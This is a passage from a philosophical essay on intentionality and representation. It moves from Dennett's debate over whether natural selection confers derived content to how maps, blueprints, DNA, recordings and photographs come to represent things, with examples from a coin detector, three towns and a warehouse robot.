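Dennett answers with Fodor's objection that Dretske has to draw a line between the period when a state is acquiring its content and the later period when it can be wrong, and any such line seems arbitrary. Dennett adds that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its content, trial and error over the history of a species should be able to give innate states theirs. He means this as a criticism, since Dretske does not believe in innate beliefs. But someone who thinks learning produces original content could accept the comparison and conclude that natural selection produces it too.

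Beisecker (2006), in *Dennett's Overlooked Originality*, also thinks Dennett gives up original intentionality too quickly. Beisecker wants to use it to distinguish grades of mentality, within an account that otherwise keeps to the spirit of Dennett's and allows for machines with minds. This puts premise 1 in doubt, because a system's grade would presumably depend on what it can do and not on whether somebody built it. The coin detector and the robot could then have different kinds of content, although both are artefacts.

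Dennett also imagines a robot whose designers cannot decipher its utterances and have to ask the robot what those utterances mean. He takes the possibility of such a machine to show that there is no original intentionality of the deep, metaphysical kind. Levy (2003), in *How to Psychoanalyze a Robot*, replies that this does not follow, even if someone could build the robot. The case seems to show only that designers may not know what their machine's states mean. People can be ignorant of a meaning they helped create, as when someone cannot read her own old shorthand, so the designers' ignorance is compatible with the robot's content being either original or derived.

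### What genes have to lend

Fodor and Searle accept premise 1 and think that people are different, so they have to reject premise 3. They can still accept that people evolved. Selection explains why we have stomachs that produce acid, but the acid is acidic because of its chemistry. If a thought has its content because of its causal links to things, as Fodor believes, or because of the biology of the brain, as Searle believes, then selection may explain why we have thoughts without determining what they mean.

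Dennett thinks this leaves them without an account of error. Fodor hoped to avoid what he called "Pop-Darwinian apparatus" by saying that horses cause thoughts of cows only because cows do. Dennett replies that this does not settle whether such a thought means *cow* or *cow or similar animal*, unless Fodor relies on introspection or on what the thought is for. This is a serious difficulty for Fodor's theory, but it does not show that premise 3 is true, because a theory of error based on natural selection might itself be a theory of original content.

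Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa also reject premise 3. The vending machine's owner can give its state the content *quarter* because she already has thoughts about quarters, but genes have no thoughts, so they have no content to give. Evolution may have given people some innate representations, but in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Adams and Aizawa deny that these are representations for the genes, since the genes do not use them.

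Dennett called the intentionality of genes a clear example of the as-if kind, and asked how something literal could depend on something metaphorical. He traced human content instead to the process of natural selection, which genes only benefit from. Selection can favour hearts because they pump blood and not because of the sound they make, and he thinks this is enough to count as purpose. But he also says the process involves no representation. Millikan agrees that nature has purposes without representing them, and adds that nothing in the process resembles belief or inference. If so, natural selection can give a state in someone's brain a function, but selection has no content of its own to pass on.

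Content can have a history without anybody having conferred it. In a dispute about whether tools can be parts of a mind, Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, distinguish what gives a mental image its meaning from what had to happen for anyone to have the image. Nobody would picture cars if nobody had invented them, but the inventors did not give anyone's mental picture of a car its meaning. Natural selection might likewise have been necessary for a mental state to exist without giving the state its content. Teleosemantic theories hold instead that a history of selection is part of what gives a state its content, but even on those theories, that history does not include anybody who intended the state to have that content.

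Adams and Aizawa also note that a community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, because people can see the flag and point to it, but cannot agree on a new meaning for a particular pattern of firing neurons. Scientists do not yet know which pattern in a woman's brain carries her wish to go to a certain restaurant, and usually learn of the wish from what she says and does. Adams and Aizawa allow that science might one day give people enough access to brain states to change this. For now, the owner of a two-bitser can change its content by deciding that it has a different job, but nobody can change the content of another person's thoughts this way.

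In *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010), Menary questions whether any of this matters for cognition, since Adams and Aizawa concede that derived and underived content differ only in how a state comes to have them. It may not matter if we want to know what a state does once it has its content, but how the state got that content does matter if we want to know whose decisions could change it.

### Can selection do a designer's work?

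Dennett needs natural selection to explain human intentionality the way a programmer's design explains a computer's. Nanay objects that philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection can explain why an organism has the traits it has.

Elliott Sober argues that selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has, because selection only eliminates individuals. Suppose an animal has a daughter with a useful mutation and a son without it. The son dies young, and the daughter has a child who inherits the mutation. The child has the trait because it arose in her mother and passed to her, and her uncle's death made no difference. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain such traits when changes accumulate over many generations. Nanay has argued against Sober elsewhere, so his point here is only that Dennett's argument depends on a controversial claim.

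Nanay's other objection would stand even if Sober were wrong. We can explain why a corkscrew's function is to open bottles just by saying that someone designed it to do so or, if it is mass-produced, that someone designed corkscrews of that type to do so. If we say that a heart's function is to pump blood because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping blood, we similarly need to know what makes this organ the same type of thing as those earlier ones. Nanay considers three answers.

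- Having the same function cannot be what makes them the same type, because function is what we are trying to explain.
- Shape and structure will not do either. A fish's heart has one auricle and a frog's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Common descent puts too much together. An eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, but a wing and a foreleg are different types of trait.

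Restricting the third answer to recent ancestors does not seem to help, because an eagle's eye and the ancient amphibian's eye seem to be of the same type, although they are as far apart in time as the two animals' forelimbs. Nanay thinks the two cases differ because selection kept favouring eyes for the same job, while the forelimb's job changed. But then we are using function to sort the traits after all. He concludes that selection is not sufficient to explain our intentionality, so ours is not derived in the way a computer's is. He therefore denies that selection is enough like a designer for premise 3 of the argument above to hold, but he does not conclude that computers cannot think.

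This objection may be too strong. It would count equally against saying that hearts are for pumping blood because selection favoured them for it, which many people accept without any view about minds. A defender of Dennett might also avoid relying on types of trait by saying that an eagle's wing has the function of flight because it descends, through a long series of copies, from limbs that selection most recently preserved for their use in flying. We could then identify the wing's function by tracing its descent and finding what selection did along that line, without first deciding which traits are wings.

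### If "derived" covers both

Dennett can still call any content "derived" if it depends on a design process outside the system, whether or not the designer has a mind. If human content depends on what selection favoured, it is then derived, and premise 3 is true by definition. But the conclusion becomes much weaker, because it no longer implies that human thoughts get their content from someone else's thoughts, as the two-bitser's states do. If "derived" is limited to content that comes from someone else's thoughts, human content that came from blind selection would still be original.

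An important part of Dennett's argument survives in the wider sense. If a history of selection helps to fix what people's thoughts mean, people may have no special authority about that meaning, and it may be indeterminate in places. Millikan accepts that selection sometimes leaves content vague or equivocal, as when it favours a sense organ for carrying two slightly different kinds of information. But she thinks these problems are local and most thoughts have fairly definite content. She also warns that a lack of evidence about what selection favoured in the past does not mean there is no fact about it.

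The wider sense also makes it harder to treat the sleeper's robot like a coin detector. Suppose that in 2250 the robot judges that a slope will bear its weight, and it slides into a ravine. Its owner never thought about that slope. She gave the robot's vision the general job of guiding it safely, and that job helps to make the judgement an error, but natural selection may have given a goat's eyes a similar job. If she had changed her mind about the project before she fell asleep, without telling anyone or altering anything, the robot would still have been wrong about the slope.

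## What a map represents, and who decides

The coin detector's state Q doesn't resemble a quarter, so it was easy to accept that the device's owner decides what Q means. It seems harder to change what a map represents, because the dots on a map of a valley have the same arrangement as the towns in the valley, whatever anyone intends. If that match were enough to make the map represent the valley, the map's content would come from its shape and not from the people who drew or read it.

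### Three towns on a sheet of paper

Suppose that, as the crow flies, Ashby is 10 km from Barton, Barton is 20 km from Corley, and Corley is 25 km from Ashby. On a map, the three dots are 2, 4 and 5 cm apart. For any two dots *x* and *y* that stand for towns *X* and *Y*,

distance from *X* to *Y* in km = 5 × distance from *x* to *y* in cm.

This pairing of dots with towns is a structural correspondence. Philosophers call it an isomorphism if it is one-to-one and every relation of interest on one side has a counterpart on the other. The matching relations can be of different kinds. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin gives the example of an ocean chart where darker colours correspond to deeper water.

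The mapmaker could have measured only the first two distances and the angle between them at Barton, which is about 108 degrees. That is enough to place the dots, and Ashby and Corley are then 5 cm apart on the map. The towns must therefore be 25 km apart, although nobody has measured that distance. If someone later wants to put a radio mast halfway between Barton and Corley, the midpoint on the map is 3.24 cm from Ashby, so the mast would be 16.2 km from the town. Philosophers of science call this kind of inference surrogative reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires every theory of scientific representation to allow for it.

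Now suppose the printer puts Corley's dot 3 cm from Barton's and 4.5 cm from Ashby's. The map then gives two wrong distances, 15 km from Corley to Barton and 22.5 km from Corley to Ashby, but it still gives the right distance between Ashby and Barton. A map of ten towns gives 45 distances, and one misplaced dot can make at most nine of them wrong.

The dot is misplaced only if it stands for Corley. A farm may lie exactly 15 km from Barton and 22.5 km from Ashby, and the dot would be in the right place for that farm. If each dot stood for whatever lay at the corresponding spot on the ground, no dot could be in the wrong place. This is much the same problem as the one with the state that meant *cow or horse in poor light*.

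The correctly printed map has a similar problem, because it fits any three places or objects whose distances apart are in the same proportions. They could be three villages 1, 2 and 2.5 km apart, or three lighthouses 100, 200 and 250 km apart on another continent. Distances alone do not even distinguish the valley from its mirror image. The dots are just as far apart when seen through the back of the sheet, but a traveller who followed the map from that side would turn right at Barton instead of left.

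Extra detail narrows down what a map fits, but only up to a point. A map with 300 towns and all the rivers is unlikely to fit another real region by chance, but it will still fit every other accurate map of the valley, and nobody thinks it is a map of those maps. Detail does not help at all if we can choose any relations we like. Maley pairs 0 °C with a height of 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm, then defines an order in which 12 cm comes before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm, so that the pairing preserves order. The same method would match 300 dots with any 300 objects.

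If the misprinted map happened to fit three Norwegian villages perfectly, it would still be an inaccurate map of Ashby, Barton and Corley, not an accurate map of the Norwegian villages. We can judge a map's accuracy only once something other than its fit has settled which region it is a map of.

### Goodman's objections to resemblance

A structural correspondence is a kind of resemblance, and Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance cannot explain representation. Resemblance is symmetric. If the map resembles the valley, the valley resembles the map, but the valley does not represent the map. Resemblance is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves. Finally, resemblance is too common, since anything resembles anything else in some respect. According to the lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, Goodman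 also observed that paintings resemble other paintings more than they resemble things in the world. Likewise, a map of Wales is more like a map of Norway than like Wales.

Some psychologists and philosophers define similarity so that one thing can be similar to another without the reverse being true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that everything is still similar to itself on this definition. Another repair is to count only similarities in relevant respects and to a sufficient degree. Requiring a certain scale, for example, would exclude the freckles. But then a map that lacked the relevant similarities would not represent the valley at all, so it could not be a bad map of the valley. A map of Atlantis is also a problem, because there is no Atlantis for it to resemble.

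Ronald Giere's answer was to include the people who use the representation. On his account, someone uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and hypothesizes that the two are alike in certain respects and to certain degrees. This gives representation the direction that resemblance lacks, because people use the map to learn about the valley and not the other way round. Only the respects the user has chosen count, and the representation can be wrong because the user's hypothesis may be false. The account still has difficulty with maps of Atlantis, since there is no such place for them to resemble.

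The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that in Giere's version the user's intentions alone make the model represent something, while similarity determines only how the model represents its target, or how accurately. That is a fair criticism of a theory meant to explain representation by similarity, but that division fits maps rather well, since the misprint made the map less accurate without making it a map of somewhere else.

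Goodman held that the core of representation is denotation, the relation that a name has to its bearer. On this view, a map denotes a valley in much the way that the valley's name does. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), he was interested in the "routes" of reference, not its "roots", so he did not explain why a particular picture denotes what it does and left that question to historians and anthropologists.

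### Maps, sentences and thermometers

A map can leave less open than a sentence does. Someone can write that Barton is 20 km from Corley without committing herself to anything about Ashby, but if she draws all three towns on a map, to scale, she commits herself to all three distances. Empty space on a map can also have content. Maley notes that on the plans on shopping centre walls, the absence of a marker at some point represents the absence of the landmark there, whereas a sentence that mentions one lift does not rule out a second.

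Goodman based the contrast on which differences between marks matter. Every written "a" is the same letter, whatever its size or typeface. On a map, even the smallest difference in a mark's position may matter. He called such systems dense. Pictures are dense too, and he thought they differed from maps and diagrams only in how many of their features matter. The same wavy line could be an electrocardiogram or part of a drawing by Hokusai. In the electrocardiogram only the line's position matters, but in the drawing its thickness, colour and contrast matter as well.

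Marks alone may not show how someone should read them. In *The Structure of Analog Representation*, Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022) imagine a spy and a geologist tapping the same sequence on a desk, the spy to send Morse code and the geologist to show a pattern of seismic waves. They also describe two ways of reading a population map that uses 100 shades of red for 100 population densities. One uses a list that assigns a density to each shade separately, and the other uses the rule that darker means denser. Each shade stands for the same density under both readings, but Lee and colleagues count only the reading by the general rule as analog. They conclude that a representation is analog because of the rule for interpreting it, not because of its ink or subject.

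If Maley is right that all structural representations are analog, maps belong to the same family as thermometers. The column in a liquid thermometer rises with the temperature, so it is taller at 74 °F than at 73 °F. Maley points out in *Structural and Analog Representation* that on a digital display, by contrast, "74" is only a different string of digits from "73". On Maley's account, a representation is analog if one of its magnitudes never falls as the magnitude it represents rises, and rises only when the represented magnitude has risen.

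The change need not be smooth. Suppose the column moves only in steps of 1 cm, from 0 to 100 cm, as the temperature goes from 0 to 100 °C. It has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so the two can't be paired one to one. Maley therefore requires only a homomorphism, which may pair many temperatures with one height as long as it preserves their order. The order must also be the natural one, from less to greater or greater to less, which excludes the made-up order of 12, 44 and 5 cm.

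Maley gets from thermometers to maps by asking what the represented magnitude varies with. For a wall thermometer, temperature varies with time. In a black-and-white photograph, the amount of light varies with horizontal and vertical position. A grid of thermometers, all read at the same moment, gives a heat map like those in weather forecasts. The heat map differs from the single thermometer only in that it represents temperature as varying with position instead of time. A simple building plan preserves less, because a marker is either present or absent at each point, but the markers' positions still preserve the positions of the rooms.

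Facchin argues that a map is a single vehicle with many parts, while a thermometer has many vehicles, one for each height of the column. Maley replies that a heat map made from a grid of thermometers would then be one vehicle, even though each thermometer in the grid would be many, which is strange. The reply seems right, but the likeness between maps and thermometers concerns only the form of the representation. Maley does not claim to explain why anything is a representation. A statue of Nikola Tesla in Maley's office presumably warms and cools with the room, but it does not represent the temperature. To say what a thermometer represents, Maley appeals to how people designed and use it, as we had to do for the thermostat's bimetallic strip.

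### Madagascar in a salt shaker

Callender and Cohen (2006), in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, think that people can make a map represent a region just by deciding that it does. In the same way, the salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar if you stipulate that it does. If your companion then asks which land mass is your favourite, you can answer by pointing to the salt shaker. She is more likely to understand if you have told her about the stipulation, but the salt shaker represents Madagascar either way.

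Grice's approach explains the meaning of words and signals, and Callender and Cohen extend it to models, equations and drawings. They explain representation in two stages. First, a drawing of a bridge represents the bridge because of the thoughts and intentions of the person who drew it. Second, some other theory has to explain how thoughts represent anything. They regard the first stage as almost trivial and the second as a deep mystery, and they take no side on how to explain it.

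Even if a salt shaker can represent a valley, there is reason to survey the valley because, Callender and Cohen argue, some representations are more useful than others. An upturned right hand is shaped roughly like Michigan, so people can use it to work out where places in the state are. A left hand could also represent Michigan, but it would be less convenient. In their view, resemblance affects how useful a representation is, but not whether it is one. This fits the misprinted map, which was still a map of the three towns. It also implies that if a doctor found that the original map closely matched three freckles on her patient's arm, she could make it a map of the arm just by using it as one.

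Some philosophers doubt that a decision is enough to make one thing represent another. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty claims that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument", but the Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether he can make the word mean that simply by choosing to. Boesch argues in *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2017) that a scientific model represents its target partly because scientists have established it through their shared practice, which Boesch calls licensing. This is plausible for an admiralty chart but seems too strong for maps in general. Someone who buries money in her garden and sketches the garden with a cross marking the spot has made a map, even if she never shows it to anyone.

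A more serious complaint is that nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from a salt shaker. Ruyant's *True Griceanism* (2021) reports that critics accuse Callender and Cohen of failing to distinguish symbols that merely stand for something from representations that people can learn from. If you added that the pepper mill is Mozambique and that right means east, the positions of the two would show that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique. The Stanford Encyclopedia says this goes beyond stipulating that the salt shaker represents Madagascar. It does, but the addition is itself a stipulation, a key for reading the table. The map of the valley needs a key too. Its users have to agree that the dots stand for Ashby, Barton and Corley and that a centimetre stands for 5 km, but they cannot settle by agreement whether the distances are then correct.

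### Maps that something acts on

Stipulation explains a map's content by the thoughts of its makers and users, so it cannot explain a map that is itself part of someone's thinking. Ramsey, Shea and Gładziejewski explain the content of such internal maps by how a system uses them. Roughly, a structure in a system represents something when the system uses the structure's correspondence with that thing to act. Suppose a system can detect which of two pairs of internal markers is farther apart. If the gaps between markers correspond to distances on the ground, the system can use that difference to choose the shorter journey.

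Facchin sets out Gładziejewski's version, which has four conditions modelled on ordinary maps. The structure must be similar to its target, and the system must be able to exploit that similarity, so that it tends to do better when the match is closer. The system must also be able to use the structure when the target is not affecting it, as a walker can use a map to plan a route at home. Errors must also be detectable, as when a walker following a map keeps getting lost.

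These conditions are meant to explain why a structure is a representation at all. Facchin points out that why it represents one region rather than another is a separate question, and some of Gładziejewski's followers add another theory to answer it. The case of the three towns suggests that structure alone cannot answer it, though Robert Cummins hoped it could. If use determines which region is represented, the obvious candidate is the region in which the system acts.

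Hilary Putnam's *Brains in a vat* (1981) describes an ant that, while crawling on sand, happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expects most people to agree that the ant has not made a picture of Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him. The line does not represent Churchill on either account, because nobody has stipulated that it does and nothing exploits the likeness. If the line happened to match the only safe path through some dunes, a lost walker might take it for a map and use it to get home. She would be wrong about its origin, but while she used it, it could count as a map of the dunes on both accounts.

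The accounts disagree about a map that nobody reads. Suppose a surveyor draws an accurate map of the valley, locks it in a drawer and dies, and the house burns down before anyone opens the drawer. For Callender and Cohen, the map represented the valley because she had decided that it should. If a correspondence represents only when something exploits it, the map represented nothing, which is hard to believe. Gładziejewski's conditions require only that the similarity be exploitable, but the ant's line in the dunes was also exploitable before the walker came along, and it was not a map then. To distinguish the two, we would have to add that the surveyor made her map for people to use, which makes representation depend on her intentions again.

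The verdict is more reasonable for structures that nobody made for a purpose. For example, neighbouring cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Marc Artiga argues, and Maley accepts, that this layout could be a by-product of saving energy as the brain develops, and later stages of processing might make no use of it. In that case the layout would correspond well to the visual field, but there would be no reason to call it a map.

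A robot that steers by its own map is an easier case for the view that a map can represent something without anyone deciding what it represents. Suppose a robot moves crates around a warehouse. In its first week it drives along the aisles and stores the positions of the shelves as numbers in its memory. It then plans its routes from those numbers, even while it is charging. No person has ever looked at them. If a number puts a shelf 2 m too far to the left, the robot drives into the shelf, and we can explain the collision by the mismatch between the number and the shelf's actual position. The robot's use of the numbers thus determines what counts as an error, even though nobody stipulated what each number stands for.

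Callender and Cohen could reply that the robot's engineer stipulated that whatever map the robot built would represent the place where it was working. Or they could treat the map like a thought, which belongs to the second stage of their explanation, where they allow for other theories. So the robot does not refute them, but it does show a limit to what stipulation can do. If the engineer printed out the map's numbers for a lecture and announced that they stood for Madagascar, they would represent Madagascar for her audience. The robot would still steer by them in the warehouse, and would run into a shelf if a number were wrong.

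How a map is used does not always settle which place it represents. Suppose someone moves the robot overnight to a second warehouse, identical to the first except for the position of one shelf, and in the morning the robot drives into that shelf. Its map may be an inaccurate map of the new warehouse or an accurate map of the old one, used in the wrong place. A tourist in Bradford with a street plan of Leeds clearly has a plan of the wrong city, because the publisher settled which city it represents. For the robot, the answer depends on whether we go by where it made the map or where it is using it now, and the idea of an exploited correspondence does not settle which. The doubt lessens once the robot has corrected the shelf's position on its map and worked in the new warehouse for a month.

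## Blueprints and recordings

Unlike a mapmaker, who surveys a valley that is already there, an architect draws a house that does not yet exist. Builders then work from the drawing, so a blueprint helps to cause the thing it represents. A recording is instead caused by what it represents, since the sound of a concert causes the groove in the record. Theories that explain content by causes therefore fit recordings but have difficulty explaining blueprints. Theories that explain content by people's intentions fit blueprints but have difficulty explaining recordings, because a microphone picks up a cough that nobody meant to record.

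### The builders' mistake and the draughtsman's

Suppose a plan puts the kitchen window 90 cm from the corner of the house, and the builders put it 150 cm from the corner. The owner can fairly complain that the builders made a mistake. Ten years later she wants to extend the kitchen and asks a draughtsman for a drawing of the house as it stands. He traces the old plan without visiting. His drawing matches the architect's line for line and differs from the house by the same 60 cm, but this time the mistake is in the drawing, and he has to redo it.

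Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, described a similar pair of shopping lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing the word on the list. If the detective wrote "butter" for the margarine, he should change the word. This is so whether the man or his wife wrote the shopping list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

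Direction of fit concerns which side is at fault when a plan or picture does not match the house, even though people sometimes fix the mismatch by changing the other side. If the builders put a window in the wrong place, the owner may decide that she likes it there, and the architect may amend the plan to match. This changes the instructions but does not mean that the original plan was mistaken. Direction of fit also does not depend on whether the drawing or the house came first. A neighbour who has heard about the project might sketch the house she expects to see before it is built. Her sketch is still descriptive, so if the builders move the window, the sketch is wrong.

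The architect's plan, the draughtsman's survey and the neighbour's forecast could all consist of the same lines. They differ in what people use them for, so a drawing's direction of fit can change when people's intentions change, even if its lines stay the same.

### A house that nobody has built

A blueprint can specify a window 90 cm from the corner of a house that is never built. This is hard to explain if a representation represents whatever reliably causes it, because a house that never existed can't have caused the blueprint.

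Talking about probabilities instead of causes helps a little. A blueprint usually makes it more likely that a house of a certain shape will stand on the site, so it carries information about the future. But some architects rarely get anything built, and their drawings are as exact as those of other architects.

Another view is that a blueprint specifies whatever it reliably brings about. This leads to the disjunction problem in reverse. Suppose a developer builds fifty houses from one plan, and in forty of them the builders misread a symbol and hang the back door on the wrong side. On this view, the plan specifies a door on that side, or perhaps on either side, so the builders of those forty houses followed it.

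A defender of causal theories has a better reply if they divide the blueprint into parts. The architect has dealt with many walls and windows, and her symbols for them may get their content from that experience. The unbuilt house is then a new arrangement of familiar things, much as a new sentence is a new arrangement of familiar words. This may explain how the drawing can specify a house that does not exist, but it does not explain why the drawing is an instruction, since the neighbour's forecast has the same parts in the same arrangement.

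An architect's plan combines a drawing with numerals. In *Languages of Art*, Goodman regarded drawing the plan to scale as a convenience, because a rough, distorted sketch with the same numerals and letters would prescribe the same building. Many plans carry a note that builders should not measure from the drawing. If a photocopier shrinks such a plan by 3%, a window marked 90 cm from the corner still belongs 90 cm from the corner. The same shrinkage would make every distance a walker measured on a map 3% too short.

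Goodman grouped plans with musical scores. A score determines which performances comply with it, and a plan determines which buildings comply with it. But no building complies with the plan of an unbuilt cottage or the plan of an unbuilt airport, so both plans have the same empty set of complying buildings. We want to say that different buildings *would* comply with them, but Goodman avoided appealing to merely possible things. He dealt with pictures of unicorns by treating "unicorn-picture" as a label for a kind of picture, and he could likewise distinguish cottage-plans from airport-plans. That would still leave open what makes a drawing a cottage-plan.

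### Signals that direct and describe at once

Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that a representation has directive content if its function, like a blueprint's, is to guide its users to produce the condition it specifies. She takes the function of a type of thing to be roughly what it has been doing that explains why people or nature keep reproducing it. Something can have a function that it seldom performs. For example, most blinks may not protect the eye from anything, and most human desires may never be fulfilled. Similarly, architects can keep drawing plans because builders follow them often enough, even if many houses are never built and many others differ from their plans.

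Descriptive content depends on what has to be true for the user to succeed. If Millikan wants to keep dry and believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet, the belief will help her do that only if the umbrella is there, so the belief's content is that there is an umbrella in the closet.

Some signals have both descriptive and directive content. A hen's food call brings her chicks to food she has found. Its descriptive content is that there is food here now, and its directive content is roughly that the chicks should come and eat. The call leads directly to action, so the chicks do not need to form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and draw a conclusion. Millikan thinks such signals are more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useful only to an animal that can combine them.

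She suggests that human intentions also direct and describe, but with the same content in both roles. Someone who intends to spend Friday in Leeds can use the same intention to get herself there and to plan around her absence. A blueprint can also be used in both ways. Builders follow it, while a gardener uses it to see where the window will be and plants a tree well away from that spot. If the builders then put the window behind the tree, they have departed from the plan, and the plan was also wrong as a forecast for the gardener.

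Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations have both descriptive and directive content, the core of a theory like Millikan's implies that all representations do. Roughly, every representation has a user with a job, so there is always something for the user to bring about and some condition that must hold for the user to succeed. If so, having both kinds of content cannot distinguish the hen's call from more advanced representations.

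This may be less of a problem for the contrast between the architect's plan and the draughtsman's survey. People may use the survey to lay a floor, sell the house or trace a leak, but none of these uses produces the arrangement of walls that the survey specifies. The plan's function is to produce the arrangement it specifies. That difference would remain even if the survey also had some directive content.

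### Is DNA a blueprint?

If function can supply directive content, an instruction may not need an author. DNA is often called the blueprint of the body in popular accounts, which is misleading about how bodies develop. Richard Dawkins pointed out in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that someone could measure a house and redraw its plan, because parts of the plan correspond to parts of the house. No stretch of DNA corresponds to the left thumb in this way. Dawkins preferred to compare the genome to a recipe, which nobody could reconstruct from the cake. But a recipe is also directive, so replacing the blueprint with a recipe does not settle whether genes have directive content.

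Genes carry information in the sense that they change the probabilities of outcomes, but so do many other things, such as the temperature of a crocodile's nest, which helps to determine the sex of the young. John Maynard Smith argued in 2000 that genes differ from things like nest temperature because natural selection has shaped them for their effects. He thought that selection shapes genes as a programmer shapes a program, and that this justifies speaking of genetic instructions.

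Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that a history of selection gives something a function but is not enough to give it content. Selection shaped legs for walking, but a leg is not an instruction to walk. He accepts that genes code for the order of amino acids in a protein, but not for anything else. When a cell makes a protein, its machinery works along a copy of the gene and adds one amino acid for every three bases. For example, the triplet GAG in the DNA leads to glutamic acid, and GTG leads to valine. These pairings depend on adaptor molecules that could have been different. Changing one GAG to GTG in a haemoglobin gene can lead to sickle-cell disease, but in his view the altered gene codes for valine at that point, not for the disease. Similarly, a blueprint that puts a bedroom above a busy road may cause sleepless nights without specifying them.

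Shea adds a consumer, which a leg lacks. He argued in 2007 that DNA belongs to an inheritance system whose function is to pass on traits that selection has favoured, and that the developing organism is the system's consumer. On this account, if selection favoured a gene in foxes because it led to thick fur in a cold climate, the gene has the directive content that the fox is to grow thick fur and the descriptive content that the winters are cold. The directive is unfulfilled if a cub is too badly fed to grow the fur, and the description is false if the climate has warmed. Shea at first used such content to explain only how adaptations pass down the generations. In 2013 he argued that it also helps to explain individual development, since some organisms combine what they inherit with cues from their surroundings, and selection can favour relying more on one or the other.

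Godfrey-Smith's view is safer, because biologists can identify the molecules that pair triplets with amino acids, while nothing so definite pairs a gene with fur. But Shea can explain what has gone wrong when a fox's cells all work properly and it still grows a coat that is too warm. Neither view makes the gene's content depend on anybody's decision, since cells would go on adding glutamic acid for GAG even if biologists agreed that it meant valine.

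### What a recording depends on

In an early phonograph, a singer's voice shakes a thin diaphragm, and a needle fixed to the diaphragm cuts a wavy groove. At playback, the groove shakes the needle, which shakes the diaphragm. On a disc turning 78 times a minute, the part of the groove 10 cm from the centre passes the needle at about 82 cm per second, so a note of 440 vibrations per second leaves waves about 1.9 mm long. If the singer had sung an octave higher, the waves would have been half as long.

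A digital recorder measures the sound wave many times a second (44,100 for a compact disc) and stores each measurement as a number. Each vibration of the same note takes up about 100 numbers, and each vibration of the note an octave higher takes up about 50.

The sound at playback depends on the speed as well as on the groove or the numbers. If someone plays the 78 rpm disc at 33⅓ rpm, the note comes out at 188 vibrations per second. People have to agree on a speed, but their agreement doesn't determine whose voice is on the disc. If a synthesiser happened to generate a file with the same numbers as the digital recording, the file would sound the same but would not be a recording of the singer.

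Whether a recording also represents what it records is a further question. Haugeland distinguished recording from representing in "Representational Genera", which Martin Roth summarises in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. Suppose someone photographs a note on which a clerk has written that the safe is empty. Anyone who can read the note in the photograph can recover the note's content, but that is not the photograph's content. If the safe is full, the note is false, but the photograph still records the note accurately.

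Haugeland used this distinction to defend the view that pictures and sentences differ in what they represent, not only in how they represent it. The sentence "The Earth is round" ascribes a property to an object, while a silhouette of the Earth gives only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view, though the two may seem to have the same content. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true, but the silhouette would be wrong. Turning a picture into a description therefore takes what Haugeland called wits, including knowledge of what sort of thing normally looks like that. Photographing a page takes no wits, but Haugeland replied that this doesn't count against his view, because the photograph only records the text and doesn't translate it.

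One reader of Roth's post objects that a picture and a sentence may still represent the same object and properties in different ways. Roth answers by citing a footnote added in 1997, in which Haugeland explains that he used "content" for the object as the representation presents it, whether or not anything is really like that. Another reader proposes a continuum from full-scale models through photographs, maps and graphs to sentences, where the vehicle has less of the object's structure at each stage. A blueprint's lines would fall near maps on this continuum, and its numerals near sentences.

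Kulvicki, in *Giving a Damn*, a collection of essays on Haugeland, makes recording more central. He argues that recording processes, which are witless and allow replay, are a model for pictures, graphs and diagrams but not for languages. A drawing of Atlantis is not a recording, but we might understand it as showing what a camera would have recorded there, which is not how we understand the word "Atlantis". Kulvicki gives up Haugeland's aim of distinguishing the kinds of representation by their content alone. According to Pedersen's review of *Giving a Damn*, he also asks whether recordings are representations or mere copies, and whether they have any intentionality. The comparison with pictures does not settle this, because recording could be a good model for pictures even if recordings were not about anything.

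### Photographs

Roger Scruton argued in 1981 that photographs are not representations. A painter can paint a man who never existed, or a real man as he never looked, because the painting depends on the painter's thoughts. A photograph of a man requires a man in front of the camera who looked roughly as he does in the picture. Scruton was describing an ideal photograph, which nobody has retouched. If a photographer poses a model as Venus, Scruton held, the representation of the goddess takes place in front of the camera, which only records it, as it recorded the clerk's note.

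Kendall Walton argued in 1984 that we literally see things through photographs, as we see them through mirrors and telescopes. Suppose an explorer returns from the jungle with a picture of a dinosaur. A sketch would depend on what he believed he saw, so he could have drawn the same thing after a hallucination. A photograph would not depend on his beliefs in that way.

Walton saw that this was not enough to explain why we see through photographs. A machine could scan a scene and print a description of it without relying on anyone's beliefs, but we would not see the scene through the printout. He pointed out that descriptions lead to different kinds of mistake than photographs do. A reader may confuse "house" with "hearse" because the words look alike, whereas someone looking at a house, or at a photograph of one, is more likely to mistake it for a barn.

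Unlike Scruton, Walton thought that photographs are also representations. Steenhagen, in *Sounds as perceptual mediators*, similarly argues that the sounds that reach our ears can represent their sources, and that this lets us hear a source that is not there, as when we play a recording.

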